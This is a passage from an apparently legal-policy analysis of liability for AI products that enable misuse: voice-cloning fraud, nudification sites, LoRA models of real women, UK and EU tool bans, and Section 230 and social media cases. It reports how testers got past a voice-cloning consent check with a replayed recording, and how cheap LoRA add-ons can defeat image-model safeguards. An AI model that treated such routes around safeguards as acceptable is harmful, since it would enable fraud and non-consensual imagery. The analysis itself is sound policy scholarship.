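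The reasoning matters for AI because a company that runs a voice-cloning model on its own servers produces the recording, just as Neovi produced the cheque, whereas a pencil-maker does not write the forged letter. The company could answer that a cheque is already an order to pay money, while a recording harms nobody until a scammer plays it over the phone. That puts the company further from the loss than Neovi was, though only slightly if the recording is of a voice begging a grandparent for bail.

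### Can any product be cut down to a guilty part?

Makers have good reason to fear the smaller unit. The worry can be put as an argument:

1. If part of a product has only a wrongful use, its maker is liable for that part, whatever the rest of the product does.
2. Any product that people misuse can be divided finely enough to leave a part with only that use.
3. So the maker of any product that people misuse is liable, and substantial lawful use protects nobody.

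Premise 2 is false if dividing a product means taking it to pieces, because smaller pieces usually have more uses. The download script in *Nazemian* consists of instructions for opening a connection, copying a file and unpacking it, and each of those instructions appears in many lawful programs. In *Hodosh v. Block Drug* (1987), the defendant sold toothpaste containing potassium nitrate, which a patented method used to treat sensitive teeth. To avoid liability, it argued that the relevant material was the potassium nitrate, a common chemical with many uses. The court held that the relevant material was the toothpaste, because that was what the company sold.

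A part with only one use therefore tends to appear at a middle level of a product, where someone has combined ordinary pieces for one job. The individual pieces have other uses, and so does the product as a whole.

The argument is more dangerous when a plaintiff divides the product by description. A lawyer could define a part of the Betamax as "the recording function when someone uses it to keep a pirated film". That part has only one use because the lawyer put the use into its definition. It is something a customer does, and no engineer could remove it and leave the rest of the recording function in place. Courts can refuse to count it as a part without going back to judging the whole product.

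A workable test is whether the maker treated the part as a separate thing. Signs of this are that the part was built separately, so the maker could remove it and leave the rest working, that it has its own name or button, and that the maker sells or advertises it on its own. Separate construction deserves the most weight, because it shows that someone spent effort on this function. A name is weaker evidence because a company can change it quickly, but customers also learn from it what the part is for. A separate sale is the strongest sign that the maker saw a market for the part, though a company can avoid selling it separately by bundling it with other parts.

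Once these questions have identified the unit, a court must ask whether it has a substantial lawful use. The authors suing NVIDIA say its scripts were built separately, and the case now depends largely on what else the scripts could do. Rytr's template had its own name and place in the product, but it also had a plausible honest use. Some AI products, such as apps built only to create fake nude images of real people, don't need to be divided into units. Others put the contested function behind a named setting, as Grok did with its "spicy" preset.

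The test gives different results for different parts of the voice-cloning apps. The open app has one main function, which serves narrators and film dubbers as well as fraudsters. Cloning a voice without permission is one use of that function, so a critic cannot treat it as a separate part of the app. The consent app is even less likely to fail the test. The menu app's list of public figures is a separate feature, but satirists and teachers have lawful uses for it.

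The "relative in trouble" script is the exception. Someone wrote it, and the maker could delete it without affecting anything else. On the figures used earlier, 5,000 of the menu app's million recordings a year are fraudulent, so 99.5 per cent are lawful. Suppose that customers use the script for 1,000 of the million recordings, of which 970 are frauds and 30 are exercises in courses about scams. Then 97 per cent of the recordings made with the script are fraudulent. Which figure a court sees depends on whether it considers the whole app or only the script.

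Under a rule like the patent rule, the maker would argue that 30 training exercises are a substantial lawful use, and the victim would argue that they are only occasional. A rule like condition B for digital locks would favour the victim, because few people would pay for a scam script to use in a classroom. Under a rule like condition A, the outcome would depend on why the maker wrote the script. If it came from a fraud-prevention charity and carried a training label, the maker would have a good answer even if most customers ignored the label. None of these rules applies directly to voice fraud, so a victim in the United States would have to rely on other law, and the FTC would have to rely on its powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

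The maker could also replace the script with a general language model that writes whatever dialogue a customer requests. A fraudster could then get much the same words by typing a sentence. The app might be just as useful for fraud, but a court would have no separate part to judge. A test that depends on finding a part made mainly for a wrongful use works best when a company has built one in advance, and a general-purpose model often makes building one unnecessary.

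## How AI capabilities are packaged and sold

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. People pay for these apps even though a general image model with no safeguards can often do the same thing, so the packaging must offer them something beyond the capability itself.

One model can reach users in several forms. A general assistant takes any request in ordinary words. A named mode changes the model's behaviour when the user selects it, as Grok's "spicy" preset did. A template supplies most of the request in advance, like Rytr's form for reviews. A fine-tuned variant is a version that someone has trained further for one job. A restricted tier is open only to customers the company has approved.

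These forms can reduce the skill or effort a task takes. They can also suggest the task to someone who had not thought of it, or imply that the company approves of it. The table gives rough ratings for typical cases.

| Form | Skill and effort saved | Suggestion | Sense of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Plain words replace technical settings, but the user must think of the request | Weak | Depends on what it refuses |
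| Named mode | One click replaces a carefully worded prompt | Strong, if the name hints at the use | Strong, because the company chose the name |
| Template | The user fills in a few details | Strong | Fairly strong |
| Fine-tuned variant | Someone else has already done the training | Depends on its title and sample images | Weak on a site that anyone can upload to |
| Restricted tier | The model refuses less, but the user must apply | Weak | Strong, but only for approved work |

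Reducing the skill and effort needed to misuse a product mostly helps people who already want to misuse it. Suggesting misuse or signaling approval of it can affect people who didn't, so these are closer to what "invite" means on Davis's scale. A maker can quickly remove a suggestive name, but it's much harder to make a task difficult again for fraudsters without making it difficult for everyone else.

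### Nudification sites

People made sexual deepfakes before nudification sites existed. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, the older communities relied on face-swapping programs such as DeepFaceLab, which only skilled users could operate. Diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing random noise, then made the results better and the process simpler. With commercial sites, users only had to upload a photograph.

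Gibson and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit of websites that sell nudification as a service, examining 20 of them, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Most of the sites expressly offered to undress women. Features ranged from removing the subject's clothes to placing her in sexual positions, and customers could pay with credit cards or cryptocurrency. A menu of sexual positions is a separately built feature, and it is hard to think of a lawful use for it on photographs of people who have not agreed. Customers of a site that openly offers to undress people without their consent are using it as intended, so the term "misuse" fits only when a site nominally requires consent.

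The site is only one of the technologies behind such images, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) groups into five roles: creation, distribution, discovery, infrastructure and payment. Within creation, it distinguishes the model from the interface that makes its abilities easier to use. App stores, search engines and advertising platforms help people find the interface. A user may get the idea of making such images from an advertisement before seeing the app, and a listing in a well-known app store may give the impression of approval.

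Some web pages package an AI capability without containing any AI themselves, by putting a link to a nudification app beside a named person's biography, social media accounts or official portrait. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls these "gateway" pages. The audit searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members to this material, 46 of them women. Gateway pages featured 22 members, more than the eight women who appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

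A gateway page supplies a target and often a photograph, and suggests what to do with them. There is a strong case that this invites misuse, even though the page adds nothing to what the app can do and its operator may never have worked with a model. The audit counts pages and people but does not measure how many visitors followed the links.

### Models of particular people

Other packages depend on further training. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues analysed the public descriptions of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share AI models. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants built to depict real, identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Women were the subjects of 96 per cent, and many descriptions indicated that the uploader intended the variant for making non-consensual sexual images. The variants broke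 the hosting sites' terms of service.

Many of the uploaders used a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes further training cheap. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. The uploader can share this add-on without the rest of the model. Hawkins and colleagues report that making one can take as little as 20 images, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have.

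One person's 15 minutes of work can then save thousands of strangers from doing the same. The variant can also draw this particular woman convincingly, which the original model may have been unable to do, so comparing the two would mix the effect of presentation with the effect of a new ability. A variant that depicts an actor has lawful uses, including parody and work the actor has agreed to, so the fair comparison is with an identical variant that has a plain title and no sexual sample images. The difference between those two variants would show what the presentation adds.

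### Consent checks on cloned voices

Packaging can also make misuse harder. In the Consumer Reports study of voice cloning, only two of the six companies, Resemble AI and Descript, required more than the customer's own declaration, and neither check was secure. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required customers to record the audio in real time, and that the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which was the best safeguard because it is difficult to fake unless the customer first clones the voice with another service.

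A scammer could clone a grandchild's voice on a product that asks only for a ticked box, have the clone read Descript's consent statement, and submit the recording to Descript. The scammer would rarely bother, because the first clone may be good enough for the phone call. Either way, a careful company's check protects people less when its rivals have none. If every product required a live statement that was hard to fake, the same check would stop more fraud at no extra cost to the company that introduced it.

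This is a problem for the risk-utility test because a maker could argue that its own check would have prevented almost nothing while other companies kept tick-boxes, and each of those companies could argue the same. Rules that apply to the whole market avoid this problem.

### Counting products and measuring misuse

These studies of supply show that the products exist, what they offer and whom they target. Some of this is good evidence of the products' purpose. The studies do not show how much misuse the packaging causes, because they lack data on what the same users would have done without it.

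A nudification site could produce many more images than it adds to the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one site produces 10,000 fake nudes a month. If the authorities closed it, its customers would make 5,000 of those images on rival sites and 2,000 with general image models, and would give up on the other 3,000. The site therefore adds only 3,000 images a month.

Now suppose the authorities close every such site at once. The customers who would have gone to a rival make 1,000 of their 5,000 images with general models and abandon the rest. Nudification sites as a group therefore account for 7,000 of the original 10,000 images, more than twice as many as the single site appeared to cause. A site owner in court would stress the single-site figure, while a legislator should care more about the figure for the whole group. Surveys of features or downloads don't provide either figure.

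It would be unethical to run an experiment that gives nudification tools to randomly chosen people. Researchers could instead compare places and periods before and after a ban, or test the same kind of packaging on harmless tasks. Comparing bans would still require data on what people do with general models, which probably only the companies that run those models have.

### Packaging that limits misuse

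Some companies divide a model's abilities to keep the dangerous ones away from most users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Someone who defends a hospital's network may need to know exactly how an attack works, and a rule that refused everyone would block that person as well as the attacker.

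Tiered access can change the result of a risk-utility calculation. In the earlier example, a consent check on the open voice-cloning app prevented $150,000 of fraud a year and cost $120,000, including $90,000 in losses to lawful users such as people rebuilding a lost voice. Suppose the company lets these users apply for access with medical evidence. If the scheme costs $20,000 to run and cuts their losses to $30,000, the total cost falls to $80,000. That makes the check clearly worth adopting, so the company would find it harder to defend an app without one.

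A difference in misuse rates between tiers would be weak evidence about the design, because a low rate on the restricted tier might come entirely from the choice of customers. An approved account can also be misused later, for example by an employee or by someone who steals the password.

A company can run access tiers only while it keeps the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and remove many of the safeguards. So Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

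The change doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model, so the public still received a much better hacking tool. The removal may also have made the model less useful to honest security workers, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### Three legal tests for a harmful tool

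Most laws on fake intimate images punish the people who make or share them. Britain and the European Union now also target the tool.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" (now section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003). The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the defendant made, adapted or supplied it for that use. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The maker has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and managers who consent to a company's offence or connive at it are guilty too. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026.

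Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt, presented the clause to the House of Lords as a ban on nudification tools (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). Like the US drug-equipment rule in *Posters 'N' Things*, the clause applies an objective test of what a product is for.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse (CSA) images. The maximum sentence is five years. There is no reasonable-steps defence, but a person accused of possessing or supplying the tool can defend themselves by proving that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. As of July 2026, the government had not brought this offence into force.

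The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an offence aimed at people who optimise ordinary models, for example by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a specific child. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers." The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, discovered one web page with links to optimised models of 128 named victims.

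The EU's ban covers both kinds of image. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of prohibited practices, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. A company may not put an AI system on the market if either of these is true:

- Generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, capabilities or user-facing functions make that material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

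The first condition resembles the rules on single-purpose tools, and the second resembles design-defect law, in which foreseeable misuse and missing safeguards matter. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not ban the tools used to make them. Federal law on child abuse images likewise punishes people who produce, share or possess the material, so to convict a toolmaker, prosecutors would usually have to show that it knowingly helped. California's civil law goes further. Since January 2026, it has let victims sue those who knowingly facilitate sexual deepfakes, and a firm that keeps supplying a deepfake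 pornography service after receiving notice is at particular risk.

### A general model that complies when asked

A photo editor that follows typed instructions might have no undressing button, and its advertisements might show people brightening their holiday pictures. It would still remove a colleague's clothes from a photo if a user asked.

| Rule | Nudification site | The photo editor, without safeguards | Status |
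|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 66I | Covered | Probably not covered at launch | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on child abuse image tools | Covered if made or adapted for such images | Probably not covered | Not in force as of July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered by the first condition | Covered by the second condition | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Tool not covered | Tool not covered | In force |

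In Britain, the prosecution would first have to show that a reasonable person would regard the editor as supplied *for use as* a generator of intimate images. The holiday advertisements and the many innocent uses suggest otherwise. If the prosecution fails on that point, the court never considers whether the company took reasonable steps. A reasonable person's view of the editor could change over time, though, because the company supplies its online service anew each day. If the company learned that a large share of requests were for undressing and carried on regardless, those circumstances would count too, and a jury might see the product differently. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence, but it is non-statutory and courts will have to settle the point.

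The EU's second condition applies to the editor much more easily. Any maker can foresee that some users will ask for nudes, and the editor produces them reliably without modification, so whether the ban applies depends on the editor's safeguards. This is the opposite of the approach in footnote 12 of *Grokster*. The second condition also addresses the case of a maker who deletes an incriminating template and lets a general model do the same thing, since the ban covers what the system will produce as well as its separate parts.

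The law is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the official text of the omnibus, lists measures such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is a weaker standard than "reliably prevent", the wording in the article itself. If users make a million attempts and a filter stops 99 per cent of them, 10,000 images still get through. A regulator could justify calling that filter reliable or unreliable about equally well. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

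The same condition may apply to the open voice-cloning app. The EU ban covers realistic audio of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activity, and the preamble mentions the person's voice. An app that reads any script in any voice can presumably produce such audio, so its maker would need safeguards against sexual scripts. The ban does not cover fraud, such as the script in which a grandchild begs for bail.

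### Fifteen minutes of training

The EU test is hardest to apply to open models. Suppose a company releases an image model with a safeguard against undressing people, and a stranger spends 15 minutes training a LoRA add-on that defeats it. If the add-on counts as a "significant technical modification", the company is not responsible for the result. Otherwise, the company may have to build a model that resists such training, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

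Both readings are plausible. The stranger has changed how the model works, which is ordinarily a technical modification. But the phrase includes "significant", and a change that a hobbyist can make in minutes is not obviously significant. The better reading probably depends on who did the work, so that a user who trains the model on a new set of images has made a new tool, while one who types a known trick phrase has modified nothing. The preamble somewhat supports this reading because it considers open-source releases when deciding which corrective measures are reasonable.

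Campaigners who want a strong ban disagree about what it should cover. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written while the text was still being negotiated, argued for covering only systems without adequate safeguards and warned against harming open-source development. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

The person who trains and uploads the add-on is in a weaker legal position than the company, but EU and British law describe that person's conduct differently. The EU ban applies to an "AI system", and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when further components, such as an interface, are added. An uploader could therefore argue that a bare LoRA file is neither marketed nor usable as a system. That argument would fail in Britain, where the definition of a "thing" includes information in electronic form. A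 British hosting site is not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded, but it must remove the file promptly once it finds out.

### Reaching the sellers

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, the day after the EU ban began to apply, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but Shultz and colleagues had already pointed out that much of the harm comes from small sites, often based offshore, whose operators may ignore a European fine.

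Regulators have therefore turned to the companies that help people find the tools. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* (2026) that it had sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they assess the risk and what they do to stop users from downloading illegal apps. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because an app store that lists a nudification app has not necessarily supplied an AI system.

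Gateway pages expose a similar gap. Their operators link to the tool without providing it, so the EU ban may not apply to them, and Shultz and colleagues recommend extending it. British prosecutors could try section 66I, arguing that a page with a politician's portrait beside a nudification link is a thing for "facilitating the creation" of intimate images, but a court might decide that Parliament meant the section to cover software.

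## Neutral tools and encouragement in US internet law

In the United States, a company that runs an online service has a defence that the maker of a loader or a pistol lacks. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat the company as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". If a reviewer posts a libel on a review site, the victim can sue the reviewer but not the site. The statute makes exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law, among others, so it played no part in copyright cases such as *Grokster*.

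Section 230 protects a site from liability for information provided by "another" content provider. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A site that helps develop a user's unlawful post therefore loses the defence for that post, and courts have had to decide what counts as helping.

### Required questions and an open box

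Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Before using the site, subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. They also had to choose from set answers about what they wanted in a roommate. The site used all these answers to filter searches. It also gave subscribers an "Additional Comments" box, where they could write anything. Two fair-housing groups sued, arguing that the site broke housing discrimination laws.

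The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, split eight to three in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski's majority opinion held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had written the questions, supplied the permitted answers and refused service to anyone who did not answer, so Section 230 did not protect the questions or the searches built on them.

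Some subscribers used the comment box to state racial or religious preferences, and the site published what they wrote. Kozinski held that Section 230 did protect the site here. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his reasoning that the site's "simple, generic prompt" did not make it a developer of the answers. He called such features "neutral tools". An ordinary search engine is another, since it contributes nothing unlawful when someone types in "white roommate".

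Goldman (2008) objected in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)* that the majority had in effect decided that fair-housing law mattered more than Section 230 and had then distorted the statute to fit that decision. The fair-housing groups eventually lost in 2012, when the same court held that housing law does not cover the choice of a roommate, so the site's questions had never been illegal.

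### What the courts looked at next

Accusearch ran a website that sold private telephone records. When a customer placed an order, the company passed it to an outside researcher, who obtained the records, probably by fraud or theft. When the Federal Trade Commission sued, Accusearch argued that the researchers had supplied the information and that it had only connected them with customers.

In 2009 another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, rejected that defence. It held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". The records were offensive because they were confidential, and Accusearch had advertised confidential records and paid people to get them. The judges looked at what the company had asked for, much as Justice Souter had looked at which users Grokster tried to attract. General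 encouragement to post or search would not have made the company responsible.

*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned a website called Experience Project, where anonymous members joined groups on any subject. Wesley Greer asked in a heroin group where he could buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida. The site emailed him when a dealer replied. The dealer sold Greer heroin that contained fentanyl, and it killed him. His mother alleged that the site's software had inferred members' interests from their posts and had recommended drug groups to people who wanted drugs.

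The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims. It found that the recommendations and emails worked in the same way for every subject. They helped members communicate, and the dealer and Greer had written the messages that led to the sale.

A feature can be neutral in this sense and still have a steering effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recommendations raise the rate of drug deals from two to six per 10,000 members, because they introduce buyers and sellers who would never have met. A court following *Dyroff* would still call the software a neutral tool, because it introduces gardeners to one another in the same way, although its steering effect is four deals per 10,000 members. Conversely, the questions on Roommates.com may have had little effect on discrimination, since many subscribers would have typed the same preferences into the comment box. Kozinski's test did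 not require measuring that effect, and nobody measured it.

### How the Snapchat parents avoided the statute

The trial judge in *Lemmon v. Snap*, the suit over Snapchat's speed filter, treated the filter as a neutral tool for making posts and dismissed the case under Section 230. He reasoned that users would not speed unless they wanted to capture their speed in a post.

The appeals court disagreed in 2021. Wardlaw explained that the defence applies only if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the claim concerns information that someone else provided. Snap met the first condition but neither of the others.

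To decide whether the claim treated Snap as a publisher, Wardlaw looked at the duty Snap had allegedly broken. A manufacturer has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, but a publisher, which reviews, edits and withdraws material, generally does not. Snap could have made the app safer "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate". Publishing is a cause of nearly everything that happens on Snapchat, so the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher merely because it published posts and the boys might not have sped otherwise. The information at issue also came from Snap, which had built the filter and the reward system.

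Wardlaw did not deny that the filter was a neutral tool, but she held that a company can be liable for such a tool if the claim does not blame the company for what users make with it. This holding is narrow. She noted in a footnote that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the boys their friends' speeding videos, even if those videos had encouraged the boys to drive faster.

### Can any complaint about content become one about design?

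Every post reaches its reader through some feature of a site, so a person harmed by a post could sue over the feed, alert or search box that delivered it and call it a design claim. If courts always accepted that argument, Section 230 would protect almost nobody.

In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman thought *Lemmon* had moved in that direction, because the filter's only realistic purpose was to make content for sharing. He asked how courts would treat similar claims. A TikTok user might injure a bystander while filming a stunt, never post the video, and argue that the app encourages stunts because they attract viewers. A landowner might sue YouTube for creating an urban exploration category, arguing that the category encourages trespassing. Goldman also predicted that the parents would eventually lose, in which case the ruling would only have made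 the lawsuit longer and more expensive. He based this prediction partly on the Georgia appeals ruling in *Maynard*, which the state's Supreme Court later reversed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) usually defends Section 230 strongly, but it supported the ruling. In its view, the parents were suing over Snap's own conduct, and speeding is dangerous whether or not anyone posts a video of it. EFF thought the decision gave companies no reason to censor users, since a claim that depended on users' speech would still fail. Wardlaw drew the same distinction in contrasting the case with *Dyroff*, where no liability could have existed without a third party's messages.

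This reply works well for the speed filter because the harm happened on a road. It works less well when the harm comes from looking at the screen, because a teenager who spends six hours a day on an app is using its features and viewing its content at the same time.

### The social media trials of 2026

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court faced that problem in thousands of claims that social media companies had addicted young people. She ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not "products" for product liability purposes but that plaintiffs could sue for negligence (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026). In September 2025 she let ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts testify because their opinions concerned features of the platforms rather than just content (*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction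 Cases*, 2025).

The first case to reach a jury was brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., who sued Meta over Instagram and Google over YouTube. Meta argued that infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user moves down the page, only led her to content. Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected this argument in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025). She held that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself cause harm, even if what they watch is also harmful. She added that Section 230 does not apply merely because the harm would not have happened without other people's posts.

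Kuhl told the jurors that they could not hold Meta or Google liable for allowing third-party content on their platforms or for recommending it. They could only consider whether a negligently designed or operated feature was a "substantial factor" in the harm (Calvert, 2026, *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*). In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the $6 million total was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

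Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform. Kuhl refused in June. She found substantial evidence that Meta's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta and Google both appealed in July.

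Both sides can be right about causation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a girl spends four hours a day on an app that has infinite scroll and posts she enjoys. Without infinite scroll, she would spend two and a half hours. With dull posts, she would spend half an hour, with or without infinite scroll. The company can truthfully say that the posts matter more, since replacing them with dull ones would cut her use by three and a half hours, and the girl can truthfully say that infinite scroll adds an hour and a half. It makes little sense to ask which is the real cause, because infinite scroll has an effect only when the posts are worth watching.

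Kuhl's "substantial factor" instruction allows for this, since a feature can be one cause among several. But the jurors had no such comparison for K.G.M. They had her testimony that infinite scroll and autoplay had harmed her, and an expert's opinion about what such features can do to young people. That is reasonable evidence that design played some part, but weaker evidence of how large that part was. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which Calvert quotes, pointed out that she had also been exposed to domestic abuse as a child.

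The ban on considering recommendations is also hard for jurors to follow, because infinite scroll delivers posts that the company's software has chosen. Jurors have to consider the endlessness of the feed separately from the choice of posts in it. Judges disagree about whether that is possible. In the parallel federal litigation in Oakland, California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that Section 230 barred the claim over endless feeds, because the remedy would be to publish less third-party content. She let other design claims continue, including those over weak parental controls and the difficulty of deleting an account.

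New Mexico had sued Meta, arguing that predators used its platforms to find children. Swift and Hughes (2026), in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials*, reported that a third judge, Bryan Biedscheid, allowed much more evidence about content than Kuhl did. The New Mexico jury also found against Meta in March, so Meta lost under both judges' approaches to the statute.

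Other cases ended without testing the distinction. According to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle with 47 states, ending the federal trial in Oakland before a verdict. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, and three days later Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap had settled too.

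On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit made the Section 230 defence less valuable to companies without deciding how far it reaches. Meta had appealed against Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss some of the claims. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dismissed the appeal because Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses the argument early must therefore usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. EFF called the result "absurd" and said it conflicted with the statute's purpose. The ruling weakens the benefit that Goldman values most, the ability to end a hopeless case before it becomes expensive.

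### Text and images that a model makes itself

A chatbot maker has a harder time than a social media company arguing that someone else wrote the content. American University's *What does the Meta and YouTube ruling mean for the future of tech* (2026) suggests that claims over product design could affect chatbots more for that reason.

The best argument for protecting the maker is that a model's output comes from other people's information, since the user supplies the request and the model learned its patterns from text and pictures that others created. But the statute denies the defence to anyone responsible "in part" for developing the information, and a model that composes a new paragraph does much more than pass one along, so the maker's position is strongest when the model adds little of its own.

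In *Roommates.com*, Kozinski wrote that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting loses it, because the deletion creates the libel. The table applies the same reasoning to AI products. The last column lists predictions based on the older cases, not actual rulings.

| What the user supplies | What the model adds | Source of the unlawful part | Does Section 230 probably apply? |
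|---|---|---|---|
| A libellous sentence to proofread | Correct spelling | The user | Yes |
| A question about a neighbour | An exact quotation from a web page | The page's author | Yes |
| A question about a neighbour | An invented criminal record | The model | No |
| A colleague's photo and a request for a nude | A realistic fake body | Both | Probably not |
| A scam script and a voice clip | Speech in that voice | Both, but the user chose the words and the victim | Unclear |

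The maker of the open voice-cloning app in the last row could argue that the fraud lies in the words and the false identity, both of which the user chose, and that the app handles every script the same way. A victim could reply that the words were harmless until the app spoke them in a grandchild's voice. The maker of the menu app has a much weaker defence, because it wrote the "relative in trouble" script itself. A company that calls its image editor a neutral tool, as xAI has done with Grok, has to show that the user, not the model, supplied whatever made the picture unlawful.

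No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI. During the February 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a model that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so has no protection. The Supreme Court then decided the case without interpreting the statute. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the statute's two main authors, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Their view is informative, but neither it nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

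In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection for claims about generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and the bill failed. Courts were left to apply a definition that Congress wrote in 1996.

Under *Lemmon*, a claim about how a company designed its chatbot can avoid the statute even if the output counts as someone else's information, so a plaintiff may not need to resolve that question. *Garcia*, a Florida case about a chatbot and a boy's death, relies on a similar distinction between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it.

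### Speech that encourages harm

If a company's product produces the words, the company may lose Section 230 protection but can turn to the First Amendment. Three older cases show how far the First Amendment protects speech that leads to injury.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it, a standard that few books, films or songs meet.

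*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. The boy's father had hired him. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed, holding that *Brandenburg* protects general advocacy of crime but not detailed help with committing one.

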